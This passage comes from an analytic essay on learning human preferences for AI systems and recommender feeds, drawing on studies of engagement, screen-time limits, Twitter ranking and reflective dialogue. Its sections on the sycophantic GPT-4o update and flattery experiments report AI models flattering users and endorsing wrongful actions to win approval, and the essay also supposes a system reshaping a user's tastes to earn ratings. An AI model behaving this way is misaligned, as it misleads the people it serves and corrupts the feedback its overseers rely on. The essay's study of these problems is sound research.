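Later researchers have looked for assumptions general enough to build into a system. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a 2019 proposal by Rohin Shah and others to learn people's biases along with their preferences, but ask how a system could learn the right biases without assuming some limit on the kinds of error people make. They suggest assuming resource rationality, the idea that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. For example, a shopper who grabs the first acceptable jam may think that finding a better one isn't worth five minutes. A system that assumes resource rationality can infer goals from failed plans and gives more weight to decisions people made after long thought.

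This assumption is sensible but still normative, so it supports Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion. It also explains choices made in haste better than choices made from craving, since Beth may have thought about her lunch all morning and still order the hamburger.

### A feed that keeps people scrolling

Online platforms face Beth's problem on a large scale. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to the host of a party whose guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, the host could reasonably refill it, but a guest who keeps eating chips may be hoping that someone will take them away. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform only wants to make its users happy, so any harm in their model comes from misreading behaviour, not greed.

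Each user has two systems. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to the post in front of her. If the post appeals to system 1, she moves on to the next one without deciding to. If not, system 2, which thinks ahead, decides whether she stays. System 2 also decides whether she opens the platform, and it correctly anticipates what system 1 will do.

Let b be the average value of a post to system 2 while she still wants more, and W the value of what she would otherwise do with the time. After each post, she still wants more with probability q. Once she has had enough, further posts are worth nothing to her, but each one still pulls her on to the next with probability p. The expected value of a visit is

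(b − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p),

and its expected length, in posts, is

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

If the value is negative, she stays away.

Suppose b is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8. She wants five posts on average and gains 2 from each, so a visit with no pull from system 1 is worth 10. The platform then makes its posts harder to put down.

| Chance that a post pulls her on (p) | Average length of a visit | Value of a visit to her |
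|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 posts | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 posts | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 posts | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 posts | 1 |
| 0.92 | She stays away | 0 |

Visits get longer until the user suddenly quits, reaching 15 posts in this example just before she leaves. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only p, the user gains exactly nothing at the value of p that produces the longest visits.

The platform can't detect the problem from the length of visits. If it raised q to 0.9 and left p at zero, she would read ten posts and gain 20. If it left q at 0.8 and raised p to about 0.83, she would also read ten posts but gain only 5.

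The platform shouldn't necessarily make p as small as possible, because the posts that are hard to put down may also be the better ones. If b rises by the same amount as p in this example, a visit is worth most, about 11.5, when p is around 0.55. Maximising engagement is nearly harmless when none of the available posts has much pull and all are about equally valuable. Even without pull from system 1, longer visits can be worse, as when a platform shows a long series of instructional videos to someone who needed only a short one.

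Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms survey some users after their visits to find out which case applies. If satisfaction rises with the length of a visit and then falls, the posts are probably valuable but hard to stop viewing. Relying on surveys means giving up the strict form of the evidence claim. A defender of that claim could instead use the decision to open the platform as evidence, since it resembles Amy's choice of restaurant. But in the model this decision shows only whether a visit is worth more than nothing, and the user in the table keeps coming back while the value of a visit falls from 10 to 1.

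The model also needs a normative assumption, and Kleinberg and colleagues openly state theirs, which is that system 2's preferences are the user's actual ones. That seems right for a man who scrolls until three in the morning and hates it, but less obviously right for someone who, on reflection, begrudges herself every idle minute.

### What it takes to teach an algorithm

Users can also try to correct the algorithm themselves. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks how far ahead a user has to look for this to be worthwhile. In his model, system 2 determines whether she accepts a recommendation, and system 1 determines how long she then stays. The algorithm maximises the time users spend and infers what kind of user each one is from what she accepts or declines.

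In one of Shirali's examples, a woman wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose a session of calm music is worth 10 to her and a session of the singer 8, but she listens to the singer for twice as long. Many other users do want the singer, so the algorithm offers his songs first. If she declines, she gets nothing this time, but the algorithm learns that she is not one of those users and plays calm music from then on.

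Whether she declines depends on how much she cares about later sessions. If she multiplies the value of each further session by γ, accepting the singer every time is worth 8/(1 − γ), and declining once is worth 10γ/(1 − γ). Declining is better when γ is above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of sessions she takes into account, which has to exceed

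r(calm)/(r(calm) − r(singer)) = 10/(10 − 8) = 5.

A woman who looks less far ahead accepts the singer every time, and the algorithm has in effect trained her. She has to look furthest ahead when the two kinds of music are close in value. If the singer were worth 9.5, she would have to look 20 sessions ahead to gain half a unit each time.

Suppose the app adds a small button for showing disinterest, and pressing it takes effort that lowers her payoff by 1. In the new equilibrium, she presses the button when the singer comes up but still listens to him half the time. Her first session is then worth 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 3 instead of 0, and the horizon she needs falls from 5 sessions to 3.5. The button helps because she can signal disinterest without giving up all the music.

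The model assumes, generously, that users know exactly what each kind of content is worth to them and that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves. It also assumes that System 2 can always decline. Beth can't do that at lunchtime, so people like her may need more help than a button. The result also raises a separate difficulty for revealed preference. When the woman declines the singer, she gives up something worth 8 and gets nothing in its place, because she wants to influence what she is offered next. An observer who took that choice at face value would wrongly conclude that she dislikes his songs.

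### Looking for the values behind the choices

The problems so far concern which preferences to infer, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether AI systems should aim to satisfy preferences at all. They describe a dominant approach that makes four claims: people roughly maximise a utility function, rational agents maximise expected utility, an AI system should satisfy its user's preferences, and a system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

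One objection is that a preference records that someone ranks x above y but not why, and the reasons determine how they would rank something new. Suppose two men pick the train over the plane, one because he is afraid of flying and the other because he worries about the climate. A system that learns only from their choices can't predict which of them would be happy to take an electric plane.

Another objection applies to reward functions that score each moment and add up the scores. If a woman promised yesterday to meet a friend at a café at six, being there at six is good because of that promise. A reward function that depends only on her present situation leaves this out, unless the developers have included the promise in their description of the situation.

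Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept reward models for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another. For an assistant that helps someone with many parts of her life over several years, they instead propose standards that suit its role. Like a good accountant, the assistant would follow standards that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. It can then use these standards to decide what to do when the user's preferences conflict or don't cover a situation, which it can't do from her choices alone.

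In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object that revealed preferences mix a person's values with addiction, social pressure and passing fads. Someone who puts her career before her friendships makes the same choices whether her reason is ambition or fear of her father. Economists can try to filter the choices, for example by excluding those made under certain ancillary conditions, but Edelman and colleagues reply that the preferences don't show which conditions to exclude.

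They also doubt that developers can solve this by writing values down in ordinary language. For example, a student might ask an assistant that has been instructed to "be helpful" for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers would help him pass, refusing would help him learn, and explaining the ideas might do some of both. The instruction doesn't specify which kind of help to give.

As an alternative, Edelman and colleagues propose "thick" models of value, which limit what can count as a value. In one method they describe, a chatbot interviews people about a hard case and asks what they would pay attention to when deciding. Two people who would otherwise have offered opposing slogans may both answer that they would look for a kind and supportive response. Edelman and colleagues admit that most of this work is still theoretical, with few working systems.

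### When the system changes what people want

All these methods have a further problem if the system influences the values it is trying to learn. For example, a music app could earn five-star ratings from a jazz lover by finding him better jazz, or by gradually turning him into a fan of pop songs, which are easier to supply. The second plan is a complete success if we judge it by the preferences he ends up with.

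Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want, because people form many of their preferences by interacting with the things around them. They discuss a model by Micah Carroll and colleagues in which a person's reward function can change in response to what the system does. If preferences change in this way, every method of learning them favours the preferences a person has at a particular time. Inverse reinforcement learning favours those she had when the system observed her, human feedback favours those she has when she rates the result, and an engagement-based feed favours those she has while scrolling.

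Carroll and colleagues considered a cautious rule that lets a system act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every reward function in the model. Kanwal and Tran object that a system following this rule would often do nothing. Teaching a child to read might fail the test if one of her possible future selves would rather have spent the time outdoors.

If people's preferences change only because they learn more, a system can aim at what they would want if better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard this as a partial solution, since a jazz lover who comes to like pop hasn't corrected a mistake. Kanwal and Tran would instead let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, within limits on how it may change her. One limit is that she must not, looking back at the end, regret the whole course of events too much. This would rule out a feed that leaves her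 wishing she had never opened it, but not a music app that turns a jazz lover into a delighted pop fan. Kanwal and Tran therefore want separate protection against manipulation, which requires someone to decide where influence becomes manipulation.

### Who decides what counts as a value

Defenders of revealed preference can accept that clicks are a poor guide to what people value. Their best reply is that any substitute gives power to whoever defines it. A company could classify time on a rival's app as compulsive and time on its own as connection. A government could classify a religious practice as the result of social pressure. A system that follows choices at least has to respond to something the user does herself.

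Edelman and colleagues warn that slogans leave a system open to capture by whoever controls the framing. They answer that a thick model should limit only the form of values, as a grammar limits sentences without dictating what people say. I doubt that form and content separate so neatly. For example, they would exclude "acquiring wealth" because they see it as only a means to other things, but some people want wealth for its own sake, and a designer who leaves it out has overruled them. The negotiated standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose would spread the power more widely, though someone would still have to decide who takes part.

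The reply is weaker as a defence of choice, because someone also has to define what counts as a choice. A platform decides which posts appear, whether users have a button for showing disinterest, and whether to count minutes or return visits. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, the platform also can't infer a user's values from this data without an assumption about her mistakes. Following behaviour leaves the power to make these decisions with the platform and makes that power harder to notice.

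So I think the reply is mainly a reason to let users see and change the assumptions a system makes about them. The lunch app could have a setting that hides hamburgers until the next day, which Beth could turn on in the morning. She would then decide for herself what replaces her noon choices. The developers would still have to decide what the app should do when she tries to turn the setting off at noon.

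## Evidence from online platforms and AI assistants

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested a phone setting much like the one that would let Beth hide hamburgers until the next day. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram adverts. The participants installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also set a daily time limit for any app on their phone. A new limit took effect the following day, and most people who reached one could not override it immediately.

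Over twelve weeks, the group that could set limits spent 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, less on these apps than the control group. Participants weren't paid to set limits, but 78 percent set ones tight enough to restrict their use and kept them until the final weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 for three weeks' use of the limits. Mistakes and a wish to please explain this less easily than they explain the gym contracts, because participants kept choosing their limits for twelve weeks. But the surveys guided them through setting limits that matched the screen time they called ideal, and Allcott and colleagues expect the limits would have had less effect without this help.

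A second treatment measured habit by paying a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. They cut their use by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that for 12 minutes less.

Allcott and colleagues combine the two results to estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of the time people spent on the apps, or 48 minutes a day. The limits cut use by 22 of those minutes, and the rest comes from habit, since someone who scrolls less today will want to scroll less tomorrow. The estimate relies on a model of how habits fade. It is probably too low, because it assumes that the limits completely eliminated people's self-control problems.

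The 31 percent figure also depends on the study's definition of a self-control problem, which is using an app more than a person would have chosen in advance. The experiment doesn't show that the earlier choices were better.

Participants also differed widely from the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems add less than ten minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. Those who cut back and earned the bonus could concentrate better, but their happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change significantly. A few weeks may be too short for larger effects to appear.

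People can overuse an app and still benefit from it overall. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from overuse at about $20 billion a year for American users, while estimates of what users gain from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. If these figures are roughly right, people's decision to keep an app may be good evidence that they are better off with it, even though the time they spend on it is poor evidence of how much they want to use it.

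Even the decision to keep a social media app can mislead about what people want. Work from 2025 by Bursztyn and colleagues found that social media benefits users considered individually, but that its total effect is negative once harm to non-users is included. A student may keep her account only because her classmates have theirs. Her choice shows that she prefers having an account to being the only one without one, but not whether she would rather the platform did not exist, because she is never offered that option.

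### Which posts people want to see

Time limits reveal how long people want to spend on a platform, but not which posts they want to see. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examined which posts 806 Twitter users wanted to see in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The algorithm chose tweets by predicting what the person would reply to, share or linger over. For comparison, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

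Overall, participants rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than those in the other list, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers typically vary), but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger and more hostility to political opponents, and left readers feeling worse about those opponents. In Twitter's own earlier tests, people spent more time on the site when the algorithm ranked their tweets.

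These results give revealed preference mixed support. Ranking posts by engagement gave people a feed they liked at least as well as an unranked one, and the complaint applies mainly to politics. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, and the study covered only one moment in their use of the site.

Milli and colleagues then constructed a hypothetical feed based on stated preferences, keeping the ten tweets each person had rated highest out of roughly twenty. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in the algorithm's feed. But the improvement came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets by political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

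Nobody used this feed, so the exercise can't show whether people would have enjoyed it or returned to it. The engagement algorithm had also picked about half the available tweets. Readers might have welcomed civil tweets from their opponents if more had been available. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, hostility fell sharply and readers did not see more tweets from their own side. But that result depends on the researchers' judgement that hostility is bad, as well as on what users said.

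### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. It also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small group of users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it.

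OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes in the update, including ones to the model's memory and its use of recent data, may each have contributed to the model's flattery. By its account, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and learning from users' ratings probably made the shift larger. The company gives no figures that would separate the effect of users' ratings from that of the other changes.

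OpenAI was monitoring user feedback, among other things, over the weekend after the update's release, when it realised that something was wrong. So feedback may have helped both to cause the problem and to expose it. In its first post on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much weight on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Whether people prefer flattery

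Experiments can separate flattery from the other changes in an update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common flattery is. Eleven AI models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer, on average, in 51 percent of 2,000 online forum posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

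In one experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI for eight rounds. Some talked to a version instructed to treat their actions as justified. They ended up more convinced than the comparison group that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They nevertheless rated the AI's answers 9 percent higher for quality and themselves 13 percent more likely to use it again, according to an earlier version of the paper (2025).

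However, the comparison group talked to a version instructed to treat their actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Their lower ratings may show only that people prefer support to condemnation. The conflicts were also ambiguous, and some participants may have been in the right, in which case their extra confidence did them no harm.

Another experiment partly avoids this problem. The researchers asked 804 people to imagine themselves in disputes where the forum's readers had found the writer at fault, and showed each person either a flattering AI reply or one that agreed with the readers. Participants again rated the flattering reply 9 percent higher for quality. There is better reason here to think the flattering reply was the worse advice, though the participants had no friendship of their own at stake.

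*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which five hundred people had short conversations with a flattering AI, a neutral one and a challenging one, then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The flattering AI was picked by 54.6 percent, compared with the third expected from random choice. People who picked it often said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who picked another AI to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

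Picking a flattering AI is not always a mistake. Someone who has had a bad day may want sympathy and know that she is getting it. But a developer would be wrong to treat her choice as a judgment that the AI gave better advice.

Two measures of the same conversations can also imply different preferences. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users gave an objective AI an average rating of 3.66 for respect and the most flattering version 4.47. Yet they exchanged about as many messages with the objective AI (3.57) as with the flattering one (3.28). On these figures, training a model on the respect ratings would push it towards flattery, but training it on conversation length would not.

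### Where choices do better than words

People can be bad at stating in advance what they want, so asking them to do so may not help a developer whose users approve of answers that mislead them. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) asked 267 Americans to make 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, write instructions for an AI that would choose for them, and then make 13 new choices themselves. The AI's decisions could determine their bonus, so they had a reason to write good instructions.

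The researchers used Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, to predict the new choices from different kinds of information.

| What the AI knew about the person | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| A description that an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The gap between choices and instructions is small, less than half a decision in every 13, but it is very unlikely to be due to chance. It appeared for both easy and hard lotteries, and it was similar when the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Two choices were enough to match the instructions, provided they came from hard questions or from questions designed to expose departures from expected utility theory. A standard economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the same 13 choices, predicted 75 percent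 of decisions, so the older methods of revealed preference did just as well as the AI.

The success of the AI-written descriptions suggests that the information can be put into words, but that people have trouble doing it. The trouble was greatest for subjects whose choices showed patterns like the one Allais exposed in Savage. These subjects were harder to predict from either their instructions or their choices, but the loss of accuracy was larger with instructions. Subjects also did not know which source worked better for them. Instructions worked better for 28 percent of subjects and choices for 46 percent. Among the subjects for whom one source worked better, 56 percent delegated to the better AI, which is not clearly better than chance.

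To adapt an example from Ellis and Huang, a traveller who tells an AI to buy the cheapest flight may forget to rule out very long layovers, which her past bookings would show she avoids. On tasks like this, a developer who ignored people's past choices would often serve them worse. This is good support for a mild form of the claim that choices are evidence of what people want.

The experiment does not support the authority claim, however, because it scores each AI against the subjects' own later choices, which Ellis and Huang call the "ground truth". Suppose a man has thought about risk and writes "always take the higher average payment", but then keeps taking the safer lottery. By this test, an AI that follows his instructions gets those decisions wrong, and one that copies his caution gets them right. The test measures only prediction, so it can't show whether his rule or his caution would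 serve him better. Lotteries also involve little temptation, and Ellis and Huang leave problems such as present bias to future work.

### Asking people afterwards

Asking people what they think of something they have just seen or used can correct some of the errors that come from inferring what they want from what they do. A man who has spent an hour on angry political posts can say that he didn't want them, and the ratings from Twitter users suggest that many would. But asking afterwards can mislead too, since a thumbs-up and the quality ratings in the flattery experiments are also answers of this kind.

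Users can only complain about an AI assistant's flattery if they notice it. If an assistant tells a woman that she was right to shout at her sister, she may think she has received an honest opinion. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants called the flattering AI and the disapproving one fair or objective about equally often. Someone in the woman's position could give a better informed rating a month later, after learning how her sister took it, but the researchers asked for ratings right after the conversation.

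The Twitter users' answers were not reflective preferences either. Users judged about twenty tweets each by answering "yes", "no" or "indifferent", and nobody asked whether they endorsed the preferences behind their answers. The feed built from those answers kept the hostility towards their opponents, which some of them might disown on reflection. The answers are useful mainly because they differ from clicks, which gives a platform a reason to investigate further.

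### Reflection in dialogue

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tried to prompt reflection directly. In their main study, 21 people watched a simulated agent gather apples in a small grid of orchards, each belonging to a different agent, and said whether it behaved respectfully. The researchers then used a language model to guess which features each participant was relying on and to suggest others to consider. Participants could accept or reject these ideas and revise their views. The next question was about the example on which the system was least certain. A second study, with nine people, used the same method for dilemmas about self-driving cars.

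After the dialogue, each person judged 50 new scenarios, and a language model predicted those judgements from the conversation. Its predictions were 9 to 12 percent more accurate than those of a version that had the person's explanations but no reflective dialogue. The result is promising but preliminary, because the study had only 30 participants, all from one university.

The gain also has two possible explanations. The dialogue may have helped people work out what they already cared about, or it may have given them new ideas, which they then used in their judgements. For example, if the system asks a woman whether it matters who owns an orchard, she may start to judge every scenario by ownership. The system will then predict her judgements well because it suggested the standard she is using. The researchers could separate these explanations by asking people again a few weeks later, or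 by giving similar people different suggestions and checking whether they reach the same view.

The method still comes closer to reflective preference than a rating does, because it asks people for reasons and lets them change their minds. But it doesn't ask them to consider their own desires, so a developer who learns how someone thinks a respectful robot should behave may know little about whether that person wants to stop scrolling at midnight.

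### Limits and delays

A person who sets a limit on her phone is choosing her future options, as a diner does when she books a restaurant. In the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, participants kept their limits for weeks, knowing from daily experience what it was like to reach them, and reported a closer match between their actual and ideal screen time. This makes the limits better evidence of reflective preference than a decision made on a single morning, but not proof, because someone could keep a strict limit for just as long out of guilt.

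Not setting a limit is much weaker evidence of what people want. Most large platforms and phones offer limits, but few people use them, partly because the tools are hard to find in settings menus. In the experiment, where surveys drew attention to the tools, 89 percent of those who could set limits did so. Low use in ordinary phone records therefore mostly reflects menu design rather than a lack of interest in limits.

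A limit also has to allow for days when the person has a good reason to change her mind. The experiment randomly assigned people to limits they could extend immediately, after a wait of two, five or twenty minutes, or not at all. The reason for the delay is that temptation may fade quickly, so a person deciding whether to use an app twenty minutes from now will choose more like she would have in advance. Allcott and colleagues are still studying how these versions compare.

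When Beth tries to turn off her setting at noon, the lunch app could likewise wait until 12:20 to show her the hamburgers. If she still wanted one then, the developers would have better reason to think she had changed her mind, though she might only be hungrier.
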